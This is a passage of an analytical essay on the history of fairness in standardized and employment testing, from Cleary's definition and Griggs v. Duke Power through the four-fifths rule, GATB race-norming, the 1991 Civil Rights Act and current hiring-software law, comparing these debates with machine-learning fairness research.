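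A test can meet Cleary's definition of fairness even when its use helps cause the results it predicts. Suppose a school sends children who score below 85 to a class that never teaches algebra. Years later, those children do badly in mathematics, and a researcher finds that the test predicted their results well. They did badly partly because the school never taught them algebra, so the regression line cannot show whether the school placed them correctly.

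Williams did not expect the APA to endorse a moratorium, because it had "a vested interest in the testing movement". He expected no more from ETS, which earned much of its budget from tests, or from the publishers of the main intelligence tests. Cleary worked for ETS and Cole wrote for ACT, so the critics had reason to want someone else to judge whether tests were fair, though these ties do not make the profession's definitions of fairness wrong.

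Others rejected the concept of intelligence that the tests were supposed to measure. Hilliard (1979), in *The Ideology of Intelligence and I.Q. Magic in Education*, told the APA's convention that the IQ tests used in schools had no scientific or educational merit. He thought nobody had yet found a valid way to express "intelligence". If he was right, there was no point in asking whether a test measured it equally well in two groups. Williams made a similar point in 1972 with a 100-question intelligence test made up of words and expressions from Black communities, on which white people did badly. His test showed that the choice of vocabulary can reverse the ranking of two groups, but not that ordinary tests failed to predict grades.

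The critics could also point to how Southern universities had used tests. Undark's *Born of Eugenics, Can Standardized Testing Escape Its Past?* reports that South Carolina began requiring an admissions test at a public university in June 1954, weeks after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. Officials in North Carolina told a sociologist that tests were a legal way to keep Black students out, because most had received an inferior education. An unbiased test would serve this plan best, because it would accurately reflect how badly the state had taught its Black children.

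The NAACP asked for less in its 1974 resolution, which called for a moratorium "wherever such tests have not been corrected for cultural bias", implying that they could be corrected. *The Testing Dilemma for Minorities* (Franklin, 1974) added a second condition, that the state first show that every student had attended good schools. The NAACP also worked with the test makers. ETS and the College Board, which owns the SAT, sponsored the conference that led to the organization's report on minority testing (NAACP, 1976). By 1983 the NAACP was preparing Black students for the tests. *N.A.A.C.P. Launches Effort To Boost Blacks' Test Score* (Foster, 1983) described a seven-week pilot course in New York that charged about 35 high school students $12 each.

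The APA responded to the call for a moratorium by forming a committee, whose 1975 report had Cleary as its first author. According to *Examining Psychology's Contributions to the Belief in Racial Hierarchy* (Faye, Bazar and colleagues, 2021), the committee acknowledged problems with testing but blamed the misuse and misinterpretation of tests instead of the tests themselves. Flaugher, at ETS, maintained in *Some Points of Confusion in Discussing the Testing of Black Students* (1973) that testing was not a source of unfairness to minority students. He thought confusion over terms such as "validity" had kept people from seeing this, though he conceded that people often exaggerated the objectivity of psychometrics. Defenders of tests also worried that interviews would replace the tests and let in more prejudice.

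That worry was reasonable, and a school without tests can still put Black children in the lowest track. But the committee did not answer the association by distinguishing tests from their misuse, because the association's statement was almost entirely about misuse. Publishers were selling tests to the schools that misused them, and it was a weak remedy to tell those schools to interpret scores more carefully.

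### Duke Power's diploma and tests

Courts had to decide what counted as discrimination before researchers had agreed. Until 1965, the Duke Power Company's plant in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job anywhere else in the plant. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to have a high school diploma and pass tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. The passing scores were about the national median for high school graduates.

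In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company's use of a high school diploma requirement and two tests to select workers. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same two. Nobody had shown that Duke Power's requirements measured ability to do the work, and white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing well without diplomas. The Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this theory *disparate impact*.

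In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) the Court settled the order of argument. The workers must first show that a practice selects groups at very different rates, and the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by pointing to another practice that would serve the employer as well with less effect on their group. In the language of this debate, the workers begin by showing a violation of independence, and the employer can win with evidence that the score predicts the criterion.

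Just before the trial, Albemarle hired a psychologist to check its tests, and he compared current employees' scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Court objected that nobody could tell what the supervisors had based their rankings on, and that most of the employees studied were experienced and white, while the applicants were often young and Black. Testing researchers had raised similar problems with criteria and samples.

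### The four-fifths rule

*Griggs* did not say how large a difference in selection rates had to be. In 1978 four federal agencies answered in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which tell employers how the agencies will judge a test. Divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

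The agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer selected people at the rates in some of the earlier examples.

| | Lower rate | Higher rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups with base rates of 50% and 80% | 60% | 72% | 83% |
| Cole's case B, with one cutoff | 4% | 24% | 17% |
| The tests cited in *Griggs* | 6% | 58% | 10% |

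Only the first employer passes. The second would have to justify an exam that is unbiased by Cleary's definition.

The ratio is simple to calculate but doesn't account for sample size. If an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 70%, but a difference of three hires could easily be chance. If a larger employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 90%, but the gap is about seven times as large as a typical chance difference. Courts therefore often look at statistical significance as well. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts passes or failures. If 98% of one group and 92% of another pass a drug test, the ratio of pass rates is 94%, but the second group fails four times as often.

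The guidelines also include a definition of unfairness from the research of the time, under which a test may be unfair if one group scores lower and the difference is not reflected in job performance. This definition does not settle case B, where a gap of one standard deviation on the exam goes with a gap of half a standard deviation in grades. Thorndike would say that the grades do not reflect the whole gap, while Cleary would say that they reflect as much of it as an imperfect exam allows. The agencies did not choose between these views. They called fairness a developing concept and asked for studies of it only where technically feasible.

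In 2015, the computer scientists Feldman, Friedler and colleagues used the 80% figure to define disparate impact in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. As a fairness constraint on a model, the 80% figure is a loose version of independence, and it leaves out the second and third steps of the legal argument. An employer with a ratio of 60% can win by showing that its test is job-related, and an employer can lose even with a ratio of 85%.

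### Schools, diplomas and what students were taught

Courts judged school tests by different standards from one case to the next. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), a federal judge in California ruled for Black students whose schools had placed them in special education classes on the basis of IQ tests, and barred the state from using the tests to place Black children in those classes. A year later, in *PASE v. Hannon*, a federal judge in Chicago considered the same kind of test, read the questions one by one, found fewer than ten suspect and ruled for the schools. Testing researchers had already developed better ways to find biased questions, but his opinion did not rely on them.

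In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court set a standard that none of the 1970s definitions contains. It ruled that Florida could not deny diplomas to students who failed a test of basic reading and arithmetic until the state proved that the test covered what its schools had actually taught. When students first took the test in 1977, 78% of Black students and 25% of white students failed. After three attempts, about 20% of Black seniors and 2% of white seniors still had not passed. A lower court had already postponed the diploma requirement until the 1982–83 school year because older Black students had begun their education in segregated schools.

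Florida then surveyed its teachers, school districts and students, and persuaded the courts that schools were teaching the material. The requirement took effect in 1983, and the appeals court upheld it the next year. Franklin's second condition was similar to the courts' standard but stricter, since a school can cover every topic on a test and still teach it badly. The ruling also depends on what a test is for. A state that denies a diploma is judging what students have learned, so it matters whether schools taught it. A college that uses the same score to predict grades could say that it doesn't matter why a score is low.

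Critics had their largest success much later, and statistics played little part in it. In 2020, a faculty task force at the University of California reported that test scores were the best single predictor of success there (Camara, Liu and Mattern, 2025, in *Assessment for Admission, Placement, and Outcomes in Higher Education*). Scores predicted success better for low-income and underrepresented minority students than for others, and they had little effect on differences in admission rates. The task force advised against making tests optional, but the regents voted to phase them out. Students also sued the university, arguing that the tests were culturally biased. A judge temporarily barred the university from using scores at all, but mainly because students with disabilities could not easily take the tests during the pandemic. The university settled in May 2021, agreeing to ignore scores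 in admissions and scholarships. Several selective colleges, including MIT, Yale and Harvard, have since restored their test requirements.

### The Golden Rule settlement

In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued ETS and the state of Illinois over the exam for insurance agents, which Black candidates failed far more often than white candidates. The parties settled in 1984. ETS agreed that, within each subject area, it would first use questions that at least 40% of Black candidates and at least 40% of white candidates answered correctly, as long as the gap between the two groups' rates was no more than 15 percentage points. If it ran out of these, it would use the remaining questions in order, starting with the smallest gaps.

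The rule compares all Black candidates with all white candidates, whereas an analysis of differential item functioning first matches people of equal ability. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another have learned how a mortgage works. Question A is clear, so 95% of those who know the subject get it right, and 25% of the rest guess correctly. Question B is badly worded, and 70% of those who know the subject get it right, as do 40% of the rest.

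| | Group 1 right | Group 2 right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 81% | 60% | 21 points |
| Question B | 64% | 55% | 9 points |

Both questions treat people with the same knowledge alike. The rule nevertheless prefers B, because

gap = difference in knowledge × the question's power to detect knowledge

and B detects less. A test maker who followed the rule without other safeguards could fill an exam with poor questions.

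ETS accepted the settlement as a limited agreement about one licensing exam. Legislators in several states then proposed similar rules for other tests, and in 1987 ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, publicly called the settlement a mistake. Supporters replied that the rule applied only among questions on the same subject, and that a test maker with two equally good questions should pick the one with the smaller gap. Their argument, which applies the third step of the *Albemarle* argument to single questions, is fair, but the settlement did not require the questions to be equally good at detecting knowledge.

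According to Undark, the lawyer Jay Rosner later examined 276 scored SAT questions from 1998 and 2000 and found that white students did better than Black students on all of them. The Golden Rule was meant to reduce this gap. Rosner thought such a uniform result was statistically impossible unless the selection process was screening out questions that favored Black students. But if two large groups differ in what they have learned, every question that detects that learning will show a gap in the same direction. Rosner made a stronger point when he said that ETS chose questions on which high scorers on the rest of the test did well. If the whole test had the same bias, this procedure would preserve it.

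### Race-norming the General Aptitude Test Battery

The largest trial of a fairness criterion took place in public employment offices. Since the 1940s the U.S. Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, had used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of short tests of reasoning, perception and dexterity. In the early 1980s John Hunter, who with Schmidt had described the three ethical positions, analyzed about 500 earlier studies for the department and concluded that the battery could predict performance in almost every job in the economy. The department encouraged state offices to test more job seekers and refer the highest scorers to employers.

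Ranking everyone on one scale would have sent employers few Black or Hispanic workers, so from 1981 the service reported *within-group percentile scores*. According to the National Academies report on the battery, *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), the office combined an applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other). Suppose two groups average 60 and 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 60 is then at the 50th percentile in the first group and the 84th in the second. An employer who chose by percentile would in effect set the second group's cutoff 10 points lower.

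This gives both groups the same share of high scores, which is demographic parity. Hunter and Schmidt would have called it a quota. In 1986 the Justice Department's civil rights chief, William Bradford Reynolds, told the Labor Department that the practice illegally discriminated against white applicants. According to the National Academies report, the Justice Department had sharply changed its view of the law in 1981, under a new administration. The two departments agreed to wait for a study by the National Research Council rather than litigate.

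The council's committee found the battery useful but less predictive of job performance than Hunter had calculated, with a correlation of about 0.3 rather than 0.5. Data for separate groups came mostly from studies that relied on supervisors' ratings, including 113 studies with at least 25 Black and 25 nonminority workers each. The committee calculated average correlations, before statistical corrections, of 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers. A single regression line for both groups did not underpredict Black workers' ratings, so there was no reason under Cleary's definition to adjust their scores.

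The committee recommended adjusting them anyway, because of the errors. For example, suppose one regression line fits both groups, test scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.3 in each, and the minority averages one standard deviation lower on the test. Its average performance is then only 0.3 standard deviations lower. Suppose also that a good worker is anyone who performs above the majority's average, and that the majority's cutoff is its average score. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the results are as follows.

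| | Majority | Minority, same cutoff | Minority, within-group percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to employers | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| Referred, among good workers | 60% | 23% | 62% |
| Good workers, among those referred | 60% | 56% | 47% |

With one cutoff, a good minority worker is less than half as likely to be referred as a good majority worker. The committee attributed this disadvantage to the test's weakness and thought minority workers should not have to bear it. Cole had made nearly the same argument in 1972. An employer could object that fewer than half of the minority workers referred are good by this standard (last column).

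The committee offered two remedies. The service could keep using within-group percentiles, or it could use *performance-based scores*, which would give equally good workers the same chance of referral in each group. The second remedy is close to Darlington's equation for the reversed line. It leaves a gap in test scores equal to the gap in performance (0.3 standard deviations) multiplied by the test's correlation with performance (0.3), or 0.09 standard deviations. Within-group percentiles remove the whole gap, so with a test this weak the two remedies are practically the same. The committee also wanted applicants and employers to see a score that showed expected performance without regard to group.

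Critics replied that the errors fall on low scorers of every race. In the example, a good white worker and a good Black worker with the same test score have the same chance of referral under a single cutoff. Good Black workers are referred less often overall because a larger share of them have low scores, a pattern Borsboom and his colleagues later analyzed. On this view, the committee had shown only that a weak test turns away many good workers, and a bonus for one race would not help the white workers among them.

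Congress sided with the critics in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Section 106 prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban passed with almost no opposition. The act also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, after the Supreme Court had made disparate-impact cases harder to win in 1989. Employers therefore had to justify unequal selection rates but could no longer equalize them by changing scores.

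The Labor Department kept the battery without the adjustment, but most state offices stopped using it to refer people to jobs, because using unadjusted scores exposed them to lawsuits. Some employers turned to *banding*, which treats scores as tied if they differ by no more than measurement error can explain. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the usual formula gives a band of about 9 points. An employer can then use other factors, such as experience, to choose among applicants who scored between 91 and 100.

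Others changed what they tested. In *Racially Gerrymandering the Content of Police Tests*, Gottfredson (1996) criticized an exam that Nassau County, New York, had developed under pressure from the Justice Department. She argued that discrimination law rested on the false assumption that all groups would pass a fair, job-related test at the same rate, and that it therefore pushed psychologists to make tests worse. Her warning matches the one about Golden Rule questions, because an exam that measures ability less well usually shows a smaller gap between groups. But the gap can also shrink because the test drops something the job does not require, and an employer needs evidence about job performance to know which has happened.

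### Hiring software under the old law and the new

Title VII also applies to employers who use software to rank applicants. Since July 2023, a New York City law has also required employers who rely heavily on such tools to commission an independent *bias audit* every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For tools that give scores, the ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require evidence that the scores predict anything, so it covers only the first step of a disparate-impact case.

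Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median can also greatly understate a gap. Suppose 55% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants score above it, for a ratio of 73%. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spreads and the employer interviews only the top 6% of white applicants, the same cutoff admits about 2.7% of Black applicants, so the ratio of interview rates is 44%.

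Few employers have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law or has decided that its tool does not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

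*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software company can be liable for discrimination along with the employers who use its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's systems and received only rejections, sometimes within hours and at night. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims, on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions. It said in filings that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through the software during the period in question.

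Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs will need selection rates for each group to prove that it does. These will be harder to compile than in the Duke Power case, which involved two tests at one plant, because thousands of employers set up the software in different ways.

The federal government has stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allowed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for programs that receive federal money. Workers can still sue, as Mobley did, because an executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII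 in 1991. But they have to pay for their own lawyers and statisticians.

Some states, by contrast, now regulate bias in automated employment decisions. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, treat an employer's own testing for bias as relevant to its defense. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

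### What the 1991 ban means for group thresholds

Congress wrote the ban with the GATB in mind, but it seems to cover any model that scores job applicants. If so, it would rule out several of the methods in this debate, whatever their statistical merits.

| Method | Does it use group to score or select an applicant? | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Different cutoffs, as Thorndike, Cole and Hardt and colleagues propose | Yes | Prohibited |
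| A separate regression line for each group | Yes | Prohibited |
| Points added to undo a bias against foreign-sounding names | Yes, through the name | Probably prohibited |
| One formula for everyone, trained to reduce gaps | No | Unsettled |
| Choosing the valid model with the smallest gap | No | Probably allowed |

In Hunter and Schmidt's terms, the ban imposes qualified individualism. If minority applicants score lower on an employer's test but perform equally well on the job, as in Cole's case A, the employer may not lower the cutoff for them, even though this would improve its predictions. It would have to find a better test.

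Courts have allowed some departure from the ban's literal wording. In 2016, a federal appeals court considered the FBI's requirement that male trainees do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. It held that different fitness standards for men and women can be lawful if they demand the same level of fitness. Nobody has a comparable argument for different standards by race. The ban does not mention age, so it would not stop Workday's customers from adjusting scores for older applicants. It also does not cover lending, bail or college admissions, though other laws limit the use of race in each.

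The timing of a change also matters. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to captain, which 16 of 25 white candidates and 3 of 8 Black candidates passed. The impact ratio was 59%, so the city feared a lawsuit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that throwing them out was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The majority said an employer may still consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it. A company that compares several models before it scores any applicants therefore runs less legal risk than one that replaces a model after seeing whom it rejected.

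A single formula trained to reduce gaps between groups can favor traits that are more common in one group, even though it appears to avoid the ban because the finished model doesn't use an applicant's group as an input. *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) demonstrated this with a simulated company that had hired mostly on experience, of which men had more, and whose records also included hair length. A model trained to hire men and women at similar rates learned to favor long hair. This helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women, who might have done better under the openly different cutoffs that Congress prohibited.

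## What the histories of each field leave out

Researchers in both fields have written histories of these disputes, and what each history includes depends on its purpose. Hutchinson and Mitchell, who worked at Google, wrote theirs as a warning for machine learning. They trace the formal definitions from Cleary to Petersen and Novick, describe the research as stopping in 1976, and hope that their own field can "avoid such a fate".

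They turn to Cole and Zieky (2001), in *The New Faces of Fairness*, for a verdict on the period. Cole had proposed the equal opportunity rule in 1972 and had since run ETS. She and Zieky called the results of the research "ultimately disappointing". It had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair, and no statistic that could establish whether a single question was fair. They also thought the profession had done too little about the misuse of scores, a primary public concern.

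*The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) starts much earlier, with tables that English mathematicians drew up in the 1620s to set fair terms for leases of church land. Ochigame describes a recurring pattern in which someone offers a calculation as the neutral solution to a political conflict, and the people it affects organize against it.

Testing specialists have written about fairness as part of their profession's development. Geisinger's *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing* follows the research as it expanded from Black test takers to women, language minorities, immigrants and people with disabilities. *The History of Educational Measurement* (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025), written for the discipline's standard handbook, covers the whole discipline, starting with the civil service examinations of ancient China. In *Key Trends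 in Educational Assessment*, a June 2026 talk hosted by the National Council on Measurement in Education, Randy Bennett, formerly of ETS, attributes part of the decline in admissions testing to changing ideas of fairness. Cheng's 2026 comparison of testing with machine learning also includes a short history, which ends with the testing profession's current *Standards*.

The history of fairness research begins before the early 1960s, when Geisinger says it really starts. In 1923 Carl Brigham, who later created the SAT, published a study comparing the intelligence scores of national and racial groups. In 1930 he withdrew it, writing that existing tests could not support such comparisons and that his study was "without foundation". Clauser and colleagues tell this story in a note.

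### Did the research stop in 1976?

Hutchinson and Mitchell write that work on mathematical definitions of test fairness "seems to have come to a halt" right after the special issue of March 1976. This is not strictly true, since their own reference list includes later work. Petersen's expected-utility model and Hunter and Schmidt's article on ethical positions both came out later that year. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman published a new definition of an unbiased test question, which Hutchinson and Mitchell quote.

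The argument about selection also continued, and in 1978 Hunter and Schmidt were still answering Darlington in *Psychological Bulletin*. New federal guidelines on employee selection came out the same year. The Federal Aviation Administration had to consider whether its training course for air traffic controllers complied, since trainees who failed could lose their jobs as controllers. This led Lewis to simulate how much three fairness ratios vary by chance, using 18 combinations of selection rate, success rate and correlation. She had expected Thorndike's ratio to vary least, because it does not depend on how well the test predicts, but all three varied about equally. She found no compelling statistical reason to prefer one, and predicted that their acceptability would "no doubt be determined by the courts".

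The definitions also stayed in the profession's own books. A 1976 collection of readings on measurement reprinted a survey of them, *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1976). According to Cheng, early editions of the *Standards* rarely mentioned fairness. It became prominent in 1985, at first mainly as a question of prediction. The handbook that now contains Clauser and colleagues' history included a chapter on bias in test use by Cole and Moss in 1989 and one on test fairness by Camilli in 2006. Meanwhile, the National Academies committee recommended adjusting scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery, and Millsap and then Borsboom proved new results about fair measurement and selection. *Fairness in Measurement and Selection* (Zwick, 2019) returned to college admissions in the same year that Hutchinson and Mitchell's paper appeared.

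Much of the later work on fair selection took place in employment psychology, where researchers call the problem the *diversity–validity dilemma*. The selection methods that best predict job performance tend to be those on which groups differ most. In 2007 De Corte, Lievens and Sackett proposed calculating the best available compromises between the two aims. Suppose an employer has a reasoning test and a structured interview. Within each group, the test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance and the interview 0.4, and the two are unrelated to each other. The groups are 1 standard deviation apart on the test and 0.2 apart on the interview. If the employer gives them weights of w₁ and w₂, the combined score has

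correlation with performance = (0.5w₁ + 0.4w₂) ÷ √(w₁² + w₂²)

gap between groups = (1.0w₁ + 0.2w₂) ÷ √(w₁² + w₂²)

| Weights: test, interview | Correlation with performance | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5, 4 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 1, 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 1, 3 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Using the test alone is a mistake by either standard, because the mixture in the second row predicts better and has a smaller gap. Beyond that mixture, reducing the gap further always lowers accuracy, but only slightly at first. Moving from the second row to the third lowers the correlation by 0.06 and cuts the gap by almost a third.

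Under Darlington's k, employers would make the same choice by adding points for one group. Choosing weights instead keeps one formula and one cutoff for everyone. That is legally much safer under the 1991 ban on adjusting scores, which may be why employment psychologists worked on weights rather than cutoffs.

Hutchinson and Mitchell are right that the rapid production of rival formulas for fair selection ended in the late 1970s, at least in educational journals, but they claim more than that. The verdict they quote from Cole and Zieky does not show that research stopped, because it was a complaint that "the last 30 or so years" of research had failed to settle the question. Cole and Zieky were also asking for something mathematically impossible, since no statistic can unambiguously certify a test as fair when reasonable definitions of fairness contradict each other.

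Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that new definitions of fairness stopped appearing because researchers lost sight of what the public, politicians and the courts needed from them. Lewis's study is a counterexample, because she did it to meet a legal requirement. Clauser and colleagues describe a change in the idea of validity that may also have contributed. In the handbook's first edition, in 1951, a valid test was one that correlated with a criterion. Later editions put more weight on what a test measures, the consequences of using it and the argument for interpreting its scores in a certain way. One reviewer noted that correlation and prediction had almost disappeared from the validity chapter by the fourth edition, in 2006. All the main selection rules of the 1970s, apart from quotas, start from a criterion, so once specialists stopped treating prediction as the core of validity, they had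 less reason to define fairness by it. Clauser and colleagues do not draw this connection, and confirming it would take a closer study of the journals.

### Employers and Black psychologists

Much of the pressure behind the debate over test fairness came from employment, which a history of educational testing alone would miss. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on the use of AI in schools, summarizes the debate through the SAT, naming Anastasi, Cleary, Linn and Thorndike. Yet one of the first public disputes was over a factory job. In 1964 an examiner for the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant. The company had given him a five-minute screening test, which the examiner thought made no allowance for the disadvantages of "culturally deprived" groups. The Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed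 the test, so it did not decide whether the test was fair. But Congress had already reacted to the examiner's ruling, which is one reason Title VII explicitly permits professionally developed ability tests.

Hutchinson and Mitchell tell Myart's story, and Geisinger covers employment tests and the courts, so not every history has this gap. It is widest in the handbook chapter by Clauser and colleagues. None of the chapter's eight parts is about fairness, and the attention to test bias gets a couple of sentences in the closing pages. Clauser and colleagues cite several people from the fairness debate, but for other work. They cite Cleary for a paper on programmed tests, Linn as editor of the handbook's third edition, and Thorndike as editor of its second. They do not cite Thorndike's article on fairness, which came out in 1971, the same year as the second edition. They also list his 1949 book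 on personnel selection, a reminder that testing specialists did not keep schools and employers as separate as their histories do.

Black psychologists have a small part in these accounts. Hutchinson and Mitchell give the Association of Black Psychologists one sentence, as background to the definitions. They confuse its petition with its demand for a moratorium and date its founding a year late. The critics of testing in the handbook chapter's references include the journalist Walter Lippmann and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, but not Robert Williams, who helped to found the association. Clauser and colleagues openly acknowledge the harm that testing did, list leading figures who supported eugenics, and say that this history helps to explain public distrust. But they write more about the people who built the tests than about the Black psychologists who opposed them.

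This omission affects the history of ideas as well as who gets credit for them. The association objected mainly to what schools did with scores. Twenty years later, in 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick gave the consequences of testing a central place in the handbook's account of validity. The two texts make clearly similar arguments, but this does not show that Messick took the idea from the association or from anyone close to it. Clauser and colleagues think that the civil rights movement and the war on poverty partly explain why Messick and Cronbach cared about consequences, though they acknowledge that this is speculation.

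### Insurance, credit and parole

While psychologists were debating fair selection in the 1970s, American insurers were arguing with civil rights and feminist activists about fair prices. Ochigame describes how the activists argued that sorting customers by risk was discriminatory. Insurers replied with *actuarial fairness*, the principle that each person should pay for their own risk. They promoted it in advertisements and presented it as a technical matter that activists did not understand. By the early 1980s, the insurers had defeated a campaign for a federal law requiring the same insurance terms for both sexes.

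Suppose an insurer sells a pension that pays $10,000 a year for life, and that male buyers live another 15 years on average and female buyers another 18. Ignoring interest, the average man will cost $150,000 and the average woman $180,000. Actuarial fairness means charging those two prices. If equal numbers of men and women buy the pension, a single price would be $165,000, which is biased by Cleary's definition because it is consistently too low for women's costs and too high for men's.

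The insurers were therefore what Hunter and Schmidt called unqualified individualists, who use any information that improves a prediction. Their opponents, who wanted insurers to ignore sex even where it improved the prediction, were qualified individualists. As with tests, the group that gains from ignoring a characteristic depends on the data. Charging both sexes the same price helps women who buy pensions but hurts women who buy life insurance, because women tend to live longer than men. The slogan also overstated what insurers did. A woman who dies at 70 pays the same as one who dies at 95, so each pays for the average risk of her group rather than her own.

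An even older version of this dispute arose over life insurance. In 1881 insurers began to charge Black customers more and justified the difference with death rates. Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a ban in 1884. He and his allies argued that prices should reflect what Black Americans could achieve as equals, rather than past statistics. The bill passed, and five other states passed similar ones. People who now object to training models on the results of past discrimination are making a similar argument.

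In the 1970s, a proposed extension of anti-discrimination law would have banned the credit scorecards that Fair, Isaac & Company sold. According to work by Martha Poon that Ochigame cites, the company presented its scores as objective and helped make statistical scoring the accepted way for lenders to show that they complied with the law. Meanwhile, employers were losing cases like *Griggs* because they could not show that their tests predicted anything relevant.

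Hutchinson and Mitchell do not discuss these disputes, and Ochigame's essay does not discuss the testing debate. The second omission weakens one of Ochigame's main contrasts. Ochigame writes that supporters of actuarial fairness in the 1970s equated fairness with accurate prediction, whereas computer scientists today treat the two as separate goals that may have to be traded off. This is right about the insurers, but Thorndike, Darlington and Cole had all separated fairness from accuracy by 1972, and Darlington had given the trade-off a symbol. The modern approach was therefore available in another profession's journals during the insurance dispute.

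Histories of testing that go straight from college admissions to COMPAS also leave out half a century in which officials were already scoring prisoners for parole, although parole scoring resembles COMPAS more than the SAT does. Chicago sociologists proposed using regression to guide parole decisions in Illinois in the 1920s and 1930s, and such methods spread across the country in the 1980s.

### Machine learning's own critics

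Comparisons of the two fields can also make machine learning look more uniform than it is. In 2018, only two years after the COMPAS investigation, Green and Hu argued at a machine-learning conference that the field was wrong to treat fairness as a set of statistical measures and to accept historical data as a neutral record. They wanted democratic deliberation to count as much as technical analysis when institutions adopt machine-learning systems. Testing researchers took from 1966 to the mid-1970s to reach a comparable point. By then, Thorndike, Linn, and Novick and Petersen were insisting that choosing a definition of fairness meant choosing values.

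*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys and compares objections to technical fairness methods raised in philosophy, feminist studies, critical race and ethnic studies, law, anthropology, and the study of science and technology. Weinberg does not name testing among these disciplines, although testing researchers had raised some of the same objections in the 1970s.

Cheng advises machine-learning researchers to define what they are measuring before they check whether a model is fair. This is good advice, but Jacobs and Wallach gave it to the same audience in 2021. When Hutchinson and Mitchell compiled their list of gaps in 2019, they knew of no machine-learning counterpart to differential item functioning (DIF). Suk and Han's method and *FairTree* have since provided two.

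Hutchinson and Mitchell had suggested their own counterpart, which was to compare the features of people who get the same score from a model. In lending, for example, an analyst could check whether applicants with the same predicted chance of repayment have different incomes in different groups. A difference would be hard to interpret, because a group with lower incomes at the same score must be making up for it elsewhere, perhaps with smaller debts. On a reading test, a difference on one question is suspicious because all the questions are supposed to measure reading, but income and debt were not chosen to measure the same thing.

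### Lost in translation

Several of these accounts misstate the definitions of fairness. Most of the errors come from translating between the two fields' vocabularies, and the original formulas are enough to correct them.

| Account | Error | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng | Equality of opportunity means equal false positive rates | Hardt and colleagues require equal true positive rates |
| Cheng | Thorndike's ratio is the testing version of calibration | Thorndike compares the number selected with the number who would succeed; calibration concerns predicted probabilities |
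| Hutchinson and Mitchell | Petersen and Novick's extension of Cole's rule is "sufficiency" | It is separation |
| Hutchinson and Mitchell | Thorndike's equation matches independence if the variables follow bell curves | It allows a gap in scores as large as the gap in outcomes |
| Hutchinson and Mitchell | A question is unbiased if answers are unrelated to group among people with the same outcome, Y | Scheuneman compares people with the same ability |
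| *Beyond "Fairness"* | Testing researchers check fairness by comparing groups' overall results | Cleary compares people with the same score, and DIF compares people of the same ability |

Cheng's first error could mislead an auditor. Suppose a company hires 80% of capable applicants from one group and 40% from another, and 10% of incapable applicants from each. It satisfies Cheng's version of equality of opportunity but turns away capable people from the second group three times as often as from the first. The confusion may come from criminal justice, where a "positive" is usually a high-risk score, so equal false positive rates protect the people who deserve a good result. In Cheng's example, though, a positive means getting the job.

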